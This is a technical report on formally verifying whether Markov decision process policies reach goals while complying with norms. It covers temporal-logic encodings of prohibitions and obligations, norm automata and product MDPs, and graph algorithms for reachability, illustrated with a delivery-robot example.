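# Checking norm compliance and goal reachability in Markov decision process policies

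## Markov decision processes, policies, norms and goals

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of the next state for each action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Researchers in planning and in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, use MDPs to find policies that perform well. Researchers in formal verification, which proves properties of systems, use the same models to compute whether a policy meets a stated requirement, or whether any policy could. For an agent bound by rules, or norms, the requirement is to reach its goal without breaking them. For example, a delivery robot must get to the right room without crossing a closed ward.

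Policies often reach the goal by breaking a rule, or keep every rule only because they make no progress towards the goal. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) reports both kinds in a comparison of its own training method with ten others, on simulated robots that have to complete tasks among hazards. The ten other methods were set to tolerate no violations. On a navigation task called Point Goal, the algorithm CUP produced policies with an average reward of 7.2, but only 15% of their episodes were free of violations. The algorithm CPO raised that share to 86%, but its average reward was −1.5. The paper's own method had a reward of 2.4, with 68% of episodes free of violations.

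An average reward does not measure how often the agent reached its goal. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) instead reports two probabilities for each learned policy, one for reaching the goal and one for entering an unsafe state. In its two test environments, the proposed algorithm's policies had a substantial probability of reaching the goal and zero probability of violation, while policies from two rival methods reached the goal less often and had a high probability of violation. Breaking a rule therefore does not always help an agent reach its goal. Whether it does depends on the model, which is the starting point for checking.

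### The model and the delivery robot

The version of the MDP that suits this purpose carries labels. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, define it as a tuple (S, s₀, Act, P, AP, L):

- S is a finite set of states, and s₀ is the state in which the agent starts.
- Act is a finite set of actions.
- P gives, for a state x and an action a, a probability distribution over next states; P(x, a, y) is the probability of landing in y. Where P has no value for x and a, the action a is not available in x.
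- AP is a set of atomic propositions, which are plain facts such as "goal" or "ward", and L assigns to each state the facts that are true in it.

The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. Most textbook definitions also include a reward, but Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, omit it as unnecessary for their work on norms. The checks require only the labels. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, notes that a program can compute a state's labels when the agent enters it, so they don't have to be listed in advance. This helps when there are too many states to write down.

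The running example in this report is a delivery robot that starts at a point s. It can take the short way through a restricted ward r, take the long way through a service corridor l, or wait. The ward is quick and fairly safe. The corridor is worse because the robot sometimes breaks down there and sometimes finds the way blocked and returns to s.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| s (start) | short | r with probability 1 |
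| s (start) | long | l with probability 1 |
| s (start) | wait | s with probability 1 |
| r (restricted ward) | go | g with 0.95, b with 0.05 |
| l (service corridor) | go | g with 0.7, s with 0.2, b with 0.1 |
| g (goal) | stay | g with probability 1 |
| b (breakdown) | stay | b with probability 1 |

The robot has a real choice only in s. The states g and b are final, meaning that the robot stays in them once it arrives. A run is an infinite sequence of states that begins in s and follows the table, such as s, l, s, r, g, g, g, ... Repeating the final state makes every run infinite, so one definition covers both robots that stop and robots that do not.

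The goal requirement is to reach g with probability at least 0.9. A milder version asks for 0.85.

### Policies and the Markov chains they induce

The simplest policies assign one action to each state. They are deterministic, because they involve no random choice, and memoryless, because the action depends only on the current state. The robot has exactly three such policies, which can be named after the action they choose in s: "short", "long" and "wait".

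A randomised policy assigns probabilities to the actions. For example, the robot might toss a fair coin to choose between short and long every time it is in s. The choice of action under a policy with memory also depends on the past. For example, the robot might take the corridor first, then the ward if it is sent back. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a general definition that covers all of these, in which a policy maps each finite path (the history so far) to a probability distribution over actions.

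Once a policy is fixed, only chance determines how the model moves between states. The result is called the policy's induced Markov chain. Under "short", this chain moves from s to r with probability 1, and from r to g with probability 0.95 or to b with probability 0.05. Under the coin toss, it moves from s to r or l with probability 0.5 each.

For a memoryless policy, the induced chain has the same states as the MDP. Memory makes the chain larger. In *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025), its states are whole histories, of which there can be infinitely many. In practice the chain is rarely this large, because a policy seldom needs its entire past. The robot that tries the corridor first has to remember just whether it has been there, so its chain needs only two copies of s. Volk and colleagues explain that the model checker Storm stores policies with memory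 in this compact way, using a finite-state machine to track the relevant history.

The reachability probability of a policy is the probability that a run of its induced chain eventually enters a goal state. The definition has no deadline, so reaching a goal state after a thousand steps counts as much as reaching one after two. The reachability probability is the sum of the probabilities of all finite paths that end with their first visit to a goal state, where the probability of a path is the product of its transition probabilities.

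Under "short", the robot's only path to the goal is s, r, g, with probability 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. Under "wait", the only run is s, s, s, forever, which never reaches g, so the sum has no terms and the probability is 0. The policy "long, then short" has two paths to the goal: s, l, g with probability 0.7, and s, l, s, r, g with probability 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. The total is 0.89, which meets the milder requirement but is slightly too low for the stricter one.

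### Prohibitions, obligations and permissions

A norm is a rule that binds the agent. Deontic logic, the logic of duties, sorts norms into prohibitions, obligations and permissions. In the standard treatment, which Alcaraz sets out, each type can be defined in terms of the others. An obligation to do something is a prohibition on not doing it, and a permission to do something is the absence of an obligation not to do it. Norms of each type can also be conditional, such as a prohibition on stopping if the car is on the road.

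*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses a rule language named AOPL, in which a "policy" is a set of rules. AOPL has separate statements for an action that is not permitted and for an obligation to refrain from it, whereas the two are equivalent in Alcaraz's thesis. The difference hardly matters when checking a model, because in both cases the violating runs are those in which the agent performs the action.

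An agent cannot violate a permission, so a permission on its own gives a checker nothing to check. Permissions serve to make exceptions to other norms. For example, if the robot may enter the ward whenever a nurse escorts it, the general ban on entering does not apply to escorted visits. The model then needs a label for the escort, because otherwise a checker cannot distinguish lawful visits from unlawful ones.

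An agent breaks a prohibition at a definite moment, but if an obligation has no deadline, the agent can postpone it indefinitely without breaking it. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) therefore defines an obligation with three parts: a condition that triggers it, a condition that fulfils it, and a time limit. Once an obligation is triggered, the agents in that work plan to meet the fulfilling condition as they would plan to reach a goal.

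This makes obligations look much like goals, and where to draw the line between them is a modelling decision. Kasenberg and Scheutz give a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot four norms: keep all rooms clean, avoid damage to itself, do not injure humans or let them come to injury, and do not talk to people who are speaking. Cleaning is the robot's whole job, yet it is modelled as one norm among others. Keeping goals separate from norms allows a different standard for each. A modeller can reasonably require a delivery with probability 0.9, since breakdowns happen, while allowing no unlawful entry at all.

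The delivery robot has two norms, both plain prohibitions. N1 forbids entering the ward r, and N2 forbids entering the corridor l. Some of what follows uses only N1, and some uses both.

Checking such a prohibition is also a reachability problem, with the forbidden state in place of the goal. Every run under "short" passes through r, so that policy violates N1 with probability 1, regardless of how likely it is to deliver. Under "wait" the robot enters neither r nor l, so it keeps both norms, but it never delivers anything. The same reasoning gives the rest of the table. The arrival probabilities for "long" and the coin toss, and the coin toss's probability of entering r, require solving a small equation because the corridor can send the robot back any number of times.

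| Policy | Reaches g | Enters r (violates N1) | Enters l (violates N2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| long | 0.875 | 0 | 1 |
| long, then short | 0.89 | 0.2 | 1 |
| fair coin each time in s | about 0.917 | about 0.556 | 0.5 |
| wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These columns do not give the probability of compliant reachability, which means reaching the goal with no norm violated on the way and is usually the quantity of interest. Under N1, "long, then short" reaches the goal with probability 0.89 and stays out of the ward with probability 0.8. Its probability of compliant reachability is 0.7, because the path s, l, g is the only way to reach the goal without entering r. Multiplying 0.89 by 0.8 gives 0.712, which is wrong because arriving and violating are not independent events. Subtracting the violation probability of 0.2 from 0.89 gives 0.69, which is a safe lower bound. It is 0.01 too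 low because it also subtracts the runs that enter the ward and then break down, which were never counted as arrivals. When the violation probability is exactly zero, every arrival is compliant, so the two reachability probabilities are equal.

Randomised policies can matter when a requirement sets bounds on two probabilities at once. Suppose the hospital allows the robot to enter the ward in at most 60% of deliveries and wants it to arrive with probability at least 0.9. The coin toss in the table meets both demands. No deterministic policy does, even with memory, because if the first move out of s is short, the robot is certain to enter the ward, and if it is long, the robot arrives with probability at most 0.89.

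### This policy, or any policy

Checking whether a given policy keeps the norms and reaches the goal requires a different computation from checking whether at least one policy does. For a given policy, one builds its induced Markov chain and computes a single probability. To check whether such a policy exists, one works on the MDP, with all the choices still open, and finds the best value that any policy attains.

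*Policies Grow on Trees* (2024) calls a policy winning if its probability of reaching the target meets the required bound, and calls an MDP satisfiable if it has a winning policy. The robot's MDP is satisfiable for the bound 0.9 because "short" is winning, even though "wait" is not.

If a given policy fails, a better one may exist, but if no policy can succeed, further training is pointless and somebody has to change the norms, the requirement or the building. Volk and colleagues illustrate the difference with First Orchard, a children's game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. They computed the policy with the best chance of winning and found that it collects all the cherries in time with probability 0.7726. They then computed the highest probability that any policy could achieve in the full MDP, which has some 22,500 states, and got 0.9121. The policy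 that is best for winning therefore fails a requirement to collect the cherries with probability 0.9, even though another policy can meet it.

There are infinitely many policies, but for simple reachability, and for reaching a goal while avoiding something on the way, it is enough to consider memoryless deterministic ones, as Gross (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*. The robot has only three of these. Two of them, "long" and "wait", comply with N1, so the best arrival probability under N1 is 0.875. This meets the requirement of 0.85 but not the stricter one of 0.9.

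Probabilistic model checkers are the standard tools for such checks. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) names PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset as the mature general-purpose ones. For an MDP, a user can ask for the highest or lowest probability over all policies, written Pmax=? and Pmin=? in PRISM (*The P operator*).

An MDP can fail a requirement even when one of its policies meets it. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) counts an MDP as satisfying a requirement only if the induced chain of *every* policy satisfies it. PRISM follows the same convention. If the required probability is at least 0.9, it compares 0.9 with the lowest probability over all policies. For the delivery robot, the lowest probability is 0 because the robot could wait for ever, so PRISM returns "false" even though the robot arrives with probability 0.95 under the policy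 "short".

The convention makes sense in the analysis of network protocols and security systems, where it originated. There, as Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe it, the open choices in an MDP represent the order in which processes run or the moves of an attacker, so a guarantee has to cover the worst case. A robot, however, makes the open choices itself. A designer who wants to know whether the robot's task is feasible should compute the maximum probability of completing it, and one who wants to know how an installed controller behaves should fix that controller and analyse the resulting Markov chain.

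Even the maximum probability can mislead when there are several demands. "Short" reaches the goal with probability 0.95, and "wait" keeps N1 and N2 with certainty, so some policy meets each demand on its own. No policy meets both, because every path from s to g goes through r or l. This is the simplest form of norm-goal conflict, and a designer who checked the two demands separately would miss it.

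## Writing norms and goals as checkable properties

A designer who wants several demands checked together has to join them in one property, in a language that a model checker can process. For statements about a single run, the usual language is linear temporal logic (LTL). Its formulas combine the labels of the states with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if ... then" (→), and with four temporal operators:

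- X p ("next"): p holds in the next state.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or in some later state.
- G p ("always"): p holds now and in every later state.
- p U q ("until"): q holds now or later, and p holds in every state before that.

Suppose each state of the delivery robot is labeled with its own name. On the run s, l, s, r, g, g, g, ..., the formula X l is true because the second state is l, and G ¬b is true because the robot never breaks down. F g is also true. But ¬r U g is false because the robot enters r before it first reaches g.

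A policy can produce many different runs, so checking it against a formula means computing the probability that a run satisfies the formula. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) bounds this probability. For example, P≥0.9 [F g] holds in a state if runs from that state reach g with probability at least 0.9. Basic PCTL allows only one temporal operator inside the brackets, and a nested operator needs its own probability bound. PRISM and Storm also accept full LTL formulas inside the brackets. In an MDP whose choices are not fixed, the bound would have to hold for every policy, so the formulas below describe the Markov chain of a single policy.

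### Translating the rules one by one

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| N1: never enter the ward | G ¬r |
| Deliver | F g |
| Deliver, and do not enter the ward before that | ¬r U g |
| In the ward, keep the warning light on | G (r → light) |
| After a call from a nurse, go to the nurse | G (call → F nurse) |
| After a call from a nurse, be there within five steps | G (call → F≤5 nurse) |

The third formula combines the first two, and its probability is the probability of compliant reachability. With the required bound it becomes P≥0.9 [¬r U g], which the robot cannot satisfy because the highest probability it can achieve under N1 is 0.875.

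A bound on the joined formula also allows some violations. Suppose the hospital requires only P≥0.85 [¬r U g], and the robot tries the corridor up to three times before it goes through the ward. It arrives without entering the ward with probability 0.7 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.04) = 0.868, which meets the bound, but it enters the ward with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. If the ban is absolute, the designer has to state it separately from the goal, as P≥1 [G ¬r] and P≥0.85 [F g].

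The formula ¬r U g does not constrain what happens after the first arrival at g. This makes no difference for the delivery robot, which stays at g forever. But a robot that delivers and then drives home through the ward satisfies the formula and still breaks N1. If the norm still applies after the delivery, the right formula is F g ∧ G ¬r.

The last three rules in the table are conditional obligations. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) writes "p is obligatory when q" as G (q → p). This formula requires p at every moment when q holds, which suits turning on a warning light. A robot that has to go somewhere needs time to get there, so the next rule includes F.

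The operator F≤5 in the last rule adds a deadline, so the robot can't put the nurse off indefinitely. It is shorthand for nested uses of "next". For example, F≤2 p means p ∨ X (p ∨ X p). Deadlines can considerably change how policies compare. Under "long", the robot eventually delivers with probability 0.875, but it delivers within two steps with probability only 0.7, because every return to s adds two steps. Under "short", the probability of delivery is 0.95 with or without that deadline.

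### A norm that needs memory

A deadline can also be an event. Under norm N3, the robot may enter the ward, but if it does, it must report before arriving at g. We therefore give it a new action in r, "report", which leaves it in r with probability 1.

N3 concerns what happens on a move, so its formula uses three events: "enter" when the robot moves from s to r, "report" when it takes the new action, and "arrive" when it moves into g. The formula is G (enter → (¬arrive W report)). W, "weak until", is like U, except that the second event need not happen if the first condition holds forever. With U, a robot that broke down in the ward before reporting would violate the norm even though it never reached g.

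We can't judge whether the robot may now leave for g from the state r alone, because r is the same before and after the report. More generally, Gasparini, Norman and colleagues (2016) point out in *Decision Theoretic Norm-Governed Planning* that compliance with obligations that have deadlines depends on the history of an execution, so labelling individual states as violations can't capture it.

The robot itself has the same problem. Under a deterministic memoryless policy, it always takes the same action in r, so it either never reports or never leaves the ward. If it instead reports with probability p < 1 each time it is in r, and otherwise goes, it delivers through the ward in compliance with N3 with probability 0.95p. To get the full 0.95, it has to remember whether it has reported.

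A norm automaton provides this memory. The one for N3 has three states: "clear" (the robot owes no report), "owing" and "violated". It starts in "clear" and changes state as follows. Moves that carry none of the three events do not change its state.

| Automaton state | after "enter" | after "report" | after "arrive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | owing | clear | clear |
| owing | owing | clear | violated |
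| violated | violated | violated | violated |

In *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015) derive a proposition that serves the same purpose as "owing" from an LTL formula. In their example, a rescue robot that has entered a room must send the other agents a message before it leaves. They translate the formula into rules that compare only two consecutive states, which requires an extra proposition w, for "waiting", that does not describe the room or the robot. This proposition stays true from the entry until the message, and while it is true the robot must not leave.

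The next step is to combine the automaton with the robot's MDP. A state of the resulting product MDP is a pair, such as (r, owing), that gives the robot's position and the status of the norm. Five positions and three statuses make 15 pairs. Starting from (s, clear) and following every action, one finds these:

| Product state | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| (s, clear) | short | (r, owing) |
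| (s, clear) | long | (l, clear) |
| (s, clear) | wait | (s, clear) |
| (l, clear) | go | (g, clear) with 0.7, (s, clear) with 0.2, (b, clear) with 0.1 |
| (r, owing) | report | (r, clear) |
| (r, owing) | go | (g, violated) with 0.95, (b, owing) with 0.05 |
| (r, clear) | report | (r, clear) |
| (r, clear) | go | (g, clear) with 0.95, (b, clear) with 0.05 |

The four pairs that contain g or b are final. These and the four pairs in the left-hand column are the eight reachable states. The other seven can't occur. For instance, the robot is never at s with a report outstanding, because no action leads from r back to s.

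In the product, complying with N3 and making the delivery together form a plain reachability goal, which is to reach (g, clear). The policy that takes the short way, reports when in (r, owing) and goes when in (r, clear) reaches it with probability 0.95. This policy is memoryless on the product because the second half of each pair already contains what the robot has to remember. N3 therefore adds one step but leaves the robot's best chance of success at 0.95, whereas N1 lowers it to 0.875.

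### The product in general, and norms over infinite runs

The same construction works for any MDP and any deterministic automaton, meaning one with exactly one next state for each input. Let the automaton have states Q, a first state q₀ and a transition function δ. In the definition that Neufeld gives, the product's states are the pairs in S × Q, its first state is (s₀, q₀), and the actions available in (x, q) are those available in x. The probabilities are

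P×((x, q), a, (y, q′)) = P(x, a, y) if q′ = δ(q, L(x)), and 0 otherwise.

Here the automaton's input is the label L(x) of the state that the agent leaves. For N3, the only change is that the input is the event on the move. Since δ allows only one q′, the automaton adds no nondeterminism or randomness. Every run of the MDP corresponds to exactly one run of the product, with the same probability, so probabilities computed on the product also hold for the original model.

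A program can build the product outwards from the initial state without creating unreachable pairs. Gasparini and colleagues do this for teams of agents that guard a stretch of sea under four norms. Their smallest model still grew from 223 states to 2,128.

For N3, the status "violated" settles the matter at a definite moment. Some norms have no such moment. If the robot has to return to its charging station again and again, G F charger, then every finite stretch of a run is compatible both with keeping the norm and with breaking it. Checkers handle such formulas with a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has the same parts as before and in addition a list of pairs of state sets, (F₁, G₁), ..., (Fₙ, Gₙ). It accepts an infinite run if, for at least one of the pairs, the run visits some state of Fᵢ infinitely often and every state of Gᵢ only finitely often. (These sets have nothing to do with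 the operators F and G.)

Two automaton states, "at the charger" and "elsewhere", are enough for the charging norm. Its only pair has "at the charger" in the first set and an empty second set. A norm that the robot must eventually stop using the corridor for good, F G ¬l, needs the second set, which contains the automaton state for "in the corridor". For N3, the first set contains "clear" and "owing", and the second contains "violated". Every LTL formula has a deterministic Rabin automaton, so the product construction covers every norm expressible in LTL.

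### Is temporal logic too weak for norms?

Legal and social rules often have features that the table of translations doesn't cover. In Neufeld's example from traffic law, a driver must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe, so the permission sometimes overrides the prohibition. Applying the permission also requires rules that define proceeding and unsafe movement. Turning right counts as proceeding, and moving within a metre of another object might count as unsafe. Other norms, which deontic logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only after someone has broken another norm.

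Governatori (2015) combined several of these features in a small set of norms, which Neufeld retells. Put in terms of the delivery robot, the set is roughly this:

1. The robot must not enter the ward.
2. If a nurse escorts it, it may enter.
3. If it enters unlawfully, it can make up for this by sounding a signal.
4. It must not use the ward's lift.
5. If it may enter the ward, it may use the lift too.

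The obvious translation into LTL gets rule 5 wrong. It turns "must not" into "always not" and, since permission is the counterpart of prohibition, "may" into "eventually". Rule 5 then becomes F ward → F lift, which means that a robot that ever enters the ward will also use the lift. A robot that enters with a nurse and never uses the lift makes this formula false without breaking any rule. Governatori tried writing permissions as exceptions and adding an operator for compensation, but the translation of rule 5 was still wrong. He and Hashmi (2015) extended the argument and conjectured that norms probably have no proper translation into LTL.

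Alechina and colleagues (2018) replied with formulas that are satisfied by exactly the right runs. For the robot, full compliance is G (escort ∨ (¬ward ∧ ¬lift)). The formula G (escort ∨ (¬lift ∧ (¬ward ∨ signal))) also allows runs in which the robot makes up for an unlawful entry. Rule 5 is no longer stated separately, and its effect is that "escort" also excuses using the lift. Governatori had anticipated this reply and rejected it, because someone must first work out which runs comply, and LTL does not help with that.

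Neufeld points out that the two sides mean different things by representing a norm. One side wants a formula that means "p is obligatory", while the other accepts a formula that is true of the compliant runs. Neufeld proves that the first is impossible. Suppose some LTL formula O meant "p is obligatory when q" and were true of exactly the runs that comply with this obligation. Its negation, ¬O, would mean "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so a run that complies with the obligation also complies with the permission. Both O and ¬O would then have to be true of that run, which is a contradiction.

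The proof relies on treating the negated formula as a norm in its own right, with the same link between truth and compliance. Model checking requires only a formula that separates compliant runs from the others, and the proof doesn't rule out such formulas. In practice, the difficulty is finding the right formula for a long and complicated set of rules.

### Compiling norms into temporal logic

A designer can compile small sets of rules by hand. If a permission makes an exception to a norm, the designer adds the exception to that norm's condition. For example, if a nurse's escort lifts the ban on the ward, N1 changes from G ¬r to G (r → escort). When two norms conflict and one has priority, the designer restricts the weaker one to cases where the stronger one does not apply.

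For larger sets of norms, Neufeld automates the work. The designer writes the norms in defeasible deontic logic, whose rules can have exceptions and priorities and can state that one thing counts as another. For every combination of labels that a state could have, a theorem prover then derives what is obligatory and what is true. If something is obligatory but the prover cannot establish that it is true, the combination is bad. The final formula requires the agent to always avoid every bad combination.

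One of Neufeld's examples has two labels, "on" for the lights and "empty" for the room. One rule requires saving electricity if the room is empty, and under another, having the lights off counts as saving electricity. Of the four combinations, only "on" together with "empty" is bad, so the result is G ¬(on ∧ empty). The formula is correct, but it no longer mentions saving electricity, so a reader can't tell from it why the rule exists. The number of combinations doubles with each added label, but the program has to run only once, before any training.

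Two problems remain. The first is that the formula contains only state labels, so it can't refer to actions directly. Neufeld describes an action by what holds before and after it, but this often fails. Suppose a driver must sound the horn when an oncoming car swerves. Describing this action as "swerving now, not swerving next" leaves out the case in which the other driver ignores the horn, and includes the case in which that driver recovers without it. The delivery robot's "report" can't be described this way because the robot is in r both before and after it. The automaton for N3 therefore takes events as its input.

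The second problem is contrary-to-duty obligations, which are secondary duties that apply when a primary duty is violated. Neufeld shows that, under simple conditions, a formula for full compliance is the same with and without the secondary duty, since a run that never violates the primary duty never triggers the secondary one. A formula that also accepts compensated violations is the same with and without the primary duty. Neither formula captures a rule like "stay out of danger, but if you are in danger, negotiate". In Neufeld's example, a travelling merchant must follow this rule where some danger is unavoidable. Under the first formula, the merchant can't leave the area around its home. Under the second, its best route goes through both dangerous areas, as if entering them were permitted. An LTL formula only divides runs into two classes, but the merchant needs a ranking of violations,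 for instance by weights on the norms.

Neufeld suggests that a richer language, linear dynamic logic on finite traces, might help. It can express a constraint that takes effect when another fails, which would at least cover duties to compensate.

### Using a deontic logic directly

One can also leave the norms in deontic logic and consult the theorem prover while the agent learns. Neufeld's *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* does this with an agent that plays a version of Pac-Man. At each step, a program translates the current state into facts, and the prover determines whether the norms forbid the chosen action. If they do, the agent receives a penalty. The agent learned not to eat ghosts, although eating them earns points. The prover derived this ban, which the norms did not state explicitly, from a duty to be benevolent and rules about what benevolence means.

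This method handles exceptions and definitions easily, but it judges one action in one state and does not give a probability over runs, so it is a way to train a policy, not yet to check the finished one. Running the prover at every step also takes a lot of computation. Neufeld's thesis leaves out norms with deadlines, so it does not cover N3, which is easy to write in temporal logic.

### Expected Act Utilitarianism

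A third approach places a deontic logic on top of PCTL. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) object that LTL can't distinguish how an agent behaves from how it should behave. Their logic, Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU), adds an operator for "the agent ought to see to it that A", where A can be a PCTL formula such as P≥0.75 [G ¬playground].

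The meaning of "ought" in EAU is unusual because it comes from the agent's own rewards. The value of an action is the expected total reward if the agent takes it and acts optimally afterwards. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas introduced the first version of the logic in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*. In that version, an agent ought to ensure A if every optimal action guarantees A, and only the next action is considered. The 2024 version adds strategic obligations, where the agent ought to ensure A if A holds under every optimal policy when the agent follows that policy forever.

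Suppose the delivery robot earns a reward for arriving at g, and the reward decreases with arrival time. Its optimal policy is "short", which leads through the ward, so in EAU the robot *ought* to enter the ward. The hospital's ban does not affect this conclusion because it is not built into the rewards. A negative result for "the robot ought to avoid the ward" means that the rewards do not lead the robot to comply with N1. EAU does not determine whether N1 binds the robot.

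An agent in EAU never has conflicting obligations, because all its obligations derive from the same optimal actions. When two external norms conflict, a designer will find only that at least one is missing from the agent's obligations.

The model-checking algorithm for strategic obligations takes an MDP with rewards, a start state and an obligation. It computes an optimal policy by value iteration and deletes every action that this policy does not choose, which leaves a Markov chain. It then calls Storm to check the PCTL formula on this chain and returns "true" or "false". The choice of policy is the only deontic part of the check, and the rest is ordinary model checking. The definition requires the formula to hold under every optimal policy, but the algorithm checks only one, so a result of "true" can be wrong when several policies are optimal. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that the algorithm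 could be extended to check them all.

They timed the checks on a model of a cart that balances a pole, with 50,000 states, 15 actions in each state and more than three million transitions. For the seven formulas whose times they list, checking an obligation took between 20 and 25 seconds on a laptop processor. Checking whether *some* policy could ensure the same formula took between 47 and 64 seconds, probably because this check keeps all the actions in the model.

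The logic can also be evaluated in states that follow a violation, so it can handle some contrary-to-duty obligations. In one test, a drone ought to move to a checkpoint, but the wind may push it north. The researchers placed the drone in the northern cell and found that it ought to return to the start from there with probability at least 0.6. Both obligations hold only because the rewards make them optimal.

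Designers may not know which formulas to check. Even when formula length is tightly limited, there can be more than 100,000 valid obligations, most of them trivial. The 2022 work therefore included a tool that learns from a user's ratings which formulas are worth showing. In a pilot study, four graduate students rated its suggestions 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 13 for random valid formulas. This result is encouraging but preliminary because the study was so small.

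If the optimal policy fails an obligation, the designer can change the rewards and retrain, or change the policy directly. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried the second option on a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital. Each move takes the drone in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise in one of the other directions. The shortest route passes a playground, which the drone must avoid with probability at least 0.75. The highest probability of avoiding it that any policy can achieve is about 0.998.

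The search started from the policy with the highest expected reward, 142, and used two gradients, which show how small changes in the action probabilities affect the expected reward and the probability of avoiding the playground. Following the average of the two raised the probability of avoiding the playground to nearly 1, but the expected reward fell to just under 110. It worked better to alternate, following the gradient that increases this probability whenever it was below 0.75 and the gradient that increases the reward otherwise. The expected reward then settled at almost 120, while the probability moved back and forth around 0.75. A designer who uses this method should check the final policy, because the last update may have left the probability just below 0.75.

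In a further experiment, the drone was allowed over the playground if it also visited a checkpoint where staff inspect its cargo. The best policy that visited the checkpoint had an expected reward below 40, so the algorithm kept the policy that avoids the playground. The reward was low because the policies were memoryless, which meant the drone couldn't change its route after passing the inspection. The researchers remark that visiting the checkpoint would have been the better choice if the drone could do so. Taking the product of the drone's MDP and a two-state automaton that records the inspection would give the drone this ability.

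## Finding the states from which the goal can still be reached

On the product MDP, delivering while keeping the norms is an ordinary reachability goal. Whether the robot has any chance of arriving, and whether it can be certain of arriving, depPend only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. This part of the check therefore needs no arithmetic. It runs on a graph whose nodes are the states, with an arrow from x to y, labelled with the action a, wherever P(x, a, y) > 0. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2011) gives algorithms for four such checks, and the pseudocode below follows them.

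### Backward search and dead ends

The simplest check finds every state from which at least one policy arrives with positive probability. It starts at the goal and works backwards:

```
reach := the goal states
repeat
    add to reach every state that has an action
        with at least one possible next state in reach
until reach stops growing
return reach
```

For the delivery robot without norms, the set starts as {g}. The first round adds r and l, because "go" can lead from either to g, and the second round adds s. The state b is never added, since its only action leads back to b. If the program keeps a list of predecessors for each state, it looks at each transition only once. With m possible transitions, the running time is O(m), meaning it grows in proportion to m.

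The states outside the final set are dead ends. No policy can reach the goal from them, even with memory or randomisation. This is obvious in b because the robot can't move. It is less obvious in implicit dead ends, the term *SixthSense* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2010) uses for states where the agent can still act but no sequence of actions leads to the goal. For example, a robot that has taken a one-way lift to the wrong floor can still drive around, but it can't reach the goal.

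The product MDP for N3, the duty to report before arriving, has a dead end at the goal. The search starts from the target, (g, clear), and adds (l, clear) and (r, clear) in the first round, then (s, clear) and (r, owing) in the second. It never adds the other three reachable pairs, (b, clear), (b, owing) and (g, violated). In (g, violated), the robot has already delivered without reporting first, so it can no longer deliver lawfully.

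Many planning methods assume that there are no dead ends. In the standard shortest-path version of an MDP, the agent can reach the goal from every state. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld point out in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* that such a model can't represent an aeroplane that may crash if it flies into a storm.

### Arriving with certainty

That s is not a dead end is a weak result, since a chance of one in a million would be enough for it. A stronger check finds the states from which some policy arrives with probability 1. Such a state needs an action that cannot lead out of the set of such states and that may bring the agent closer to the goal. This description is circular, so the algorithm begins with all states as candidates and strikes out those that fail:

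```
candidates := all states
repeat
    found := the goal states
    repeat
        add to found every state that has an action
            whose possible next states all lie in candidates
            and at least one of them lies in found
    until found stops growing
    if found = candidates, return found
    candidates := found
```

In the robot example, the first pass finds every state except b. The second pass does not find r or l, because "go" can lead to b, which is no longer a candidate. It does not find s either, because "short" and "long" lead to states it has not found, and "wait" gets the robot no closer to the goal. The only remaining candidate is g.

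Suppose the hospital repairs the corridor so that the robot can't break down there, and "go" leads from l to g with probability 0.8 and back to s with probability 0.2. The algorithm then returns {s, l, g}. The run s, l, s, l, ... is still possible, but its probability is 0, because the chance of k returns in a row is 0.2ᵏ. This reasoning works only if chance decides whether the corridor is blocked. *Algorithms and Conditional Lower Bounds for Planning Problems* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a three-state graph whose middle state leads either to the target or back to the start. If chance picks the way, the agent reaches the target with probability 1, but an adversary could send it back every time. Planning researchers use the term "strong cyclic plan" for a policy that may have to try again but never gets stuck.

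The hospital could also accept breakdowns and have a technician return the robot to s each time. Then b would no longer be a dead end, and the robot would be certain to arrive from every state. The running example of Forejt and colleagues has a similar "reset" action after a failure, and the highest probability of success is 1 from every state. When they remove the reset and also let the cautious action fail with probability 0.1, the highest probability of success from the start falls to 0.75.

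Every pass of the outer loop except the last removes at least one state, so with n states the computation takes O(n·m) time. Faster methods exist. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, the best known bound in 2018 was O(m·n^(2/3)), where n also counts each random outcome as a node. The same problem takes only O(m) time when an adversary, instead of chance, chooses the outcomes. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (2019) largely closed this gap with a randomised algorithm whose expected running time is nearly linear.

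### Some policy or every policy

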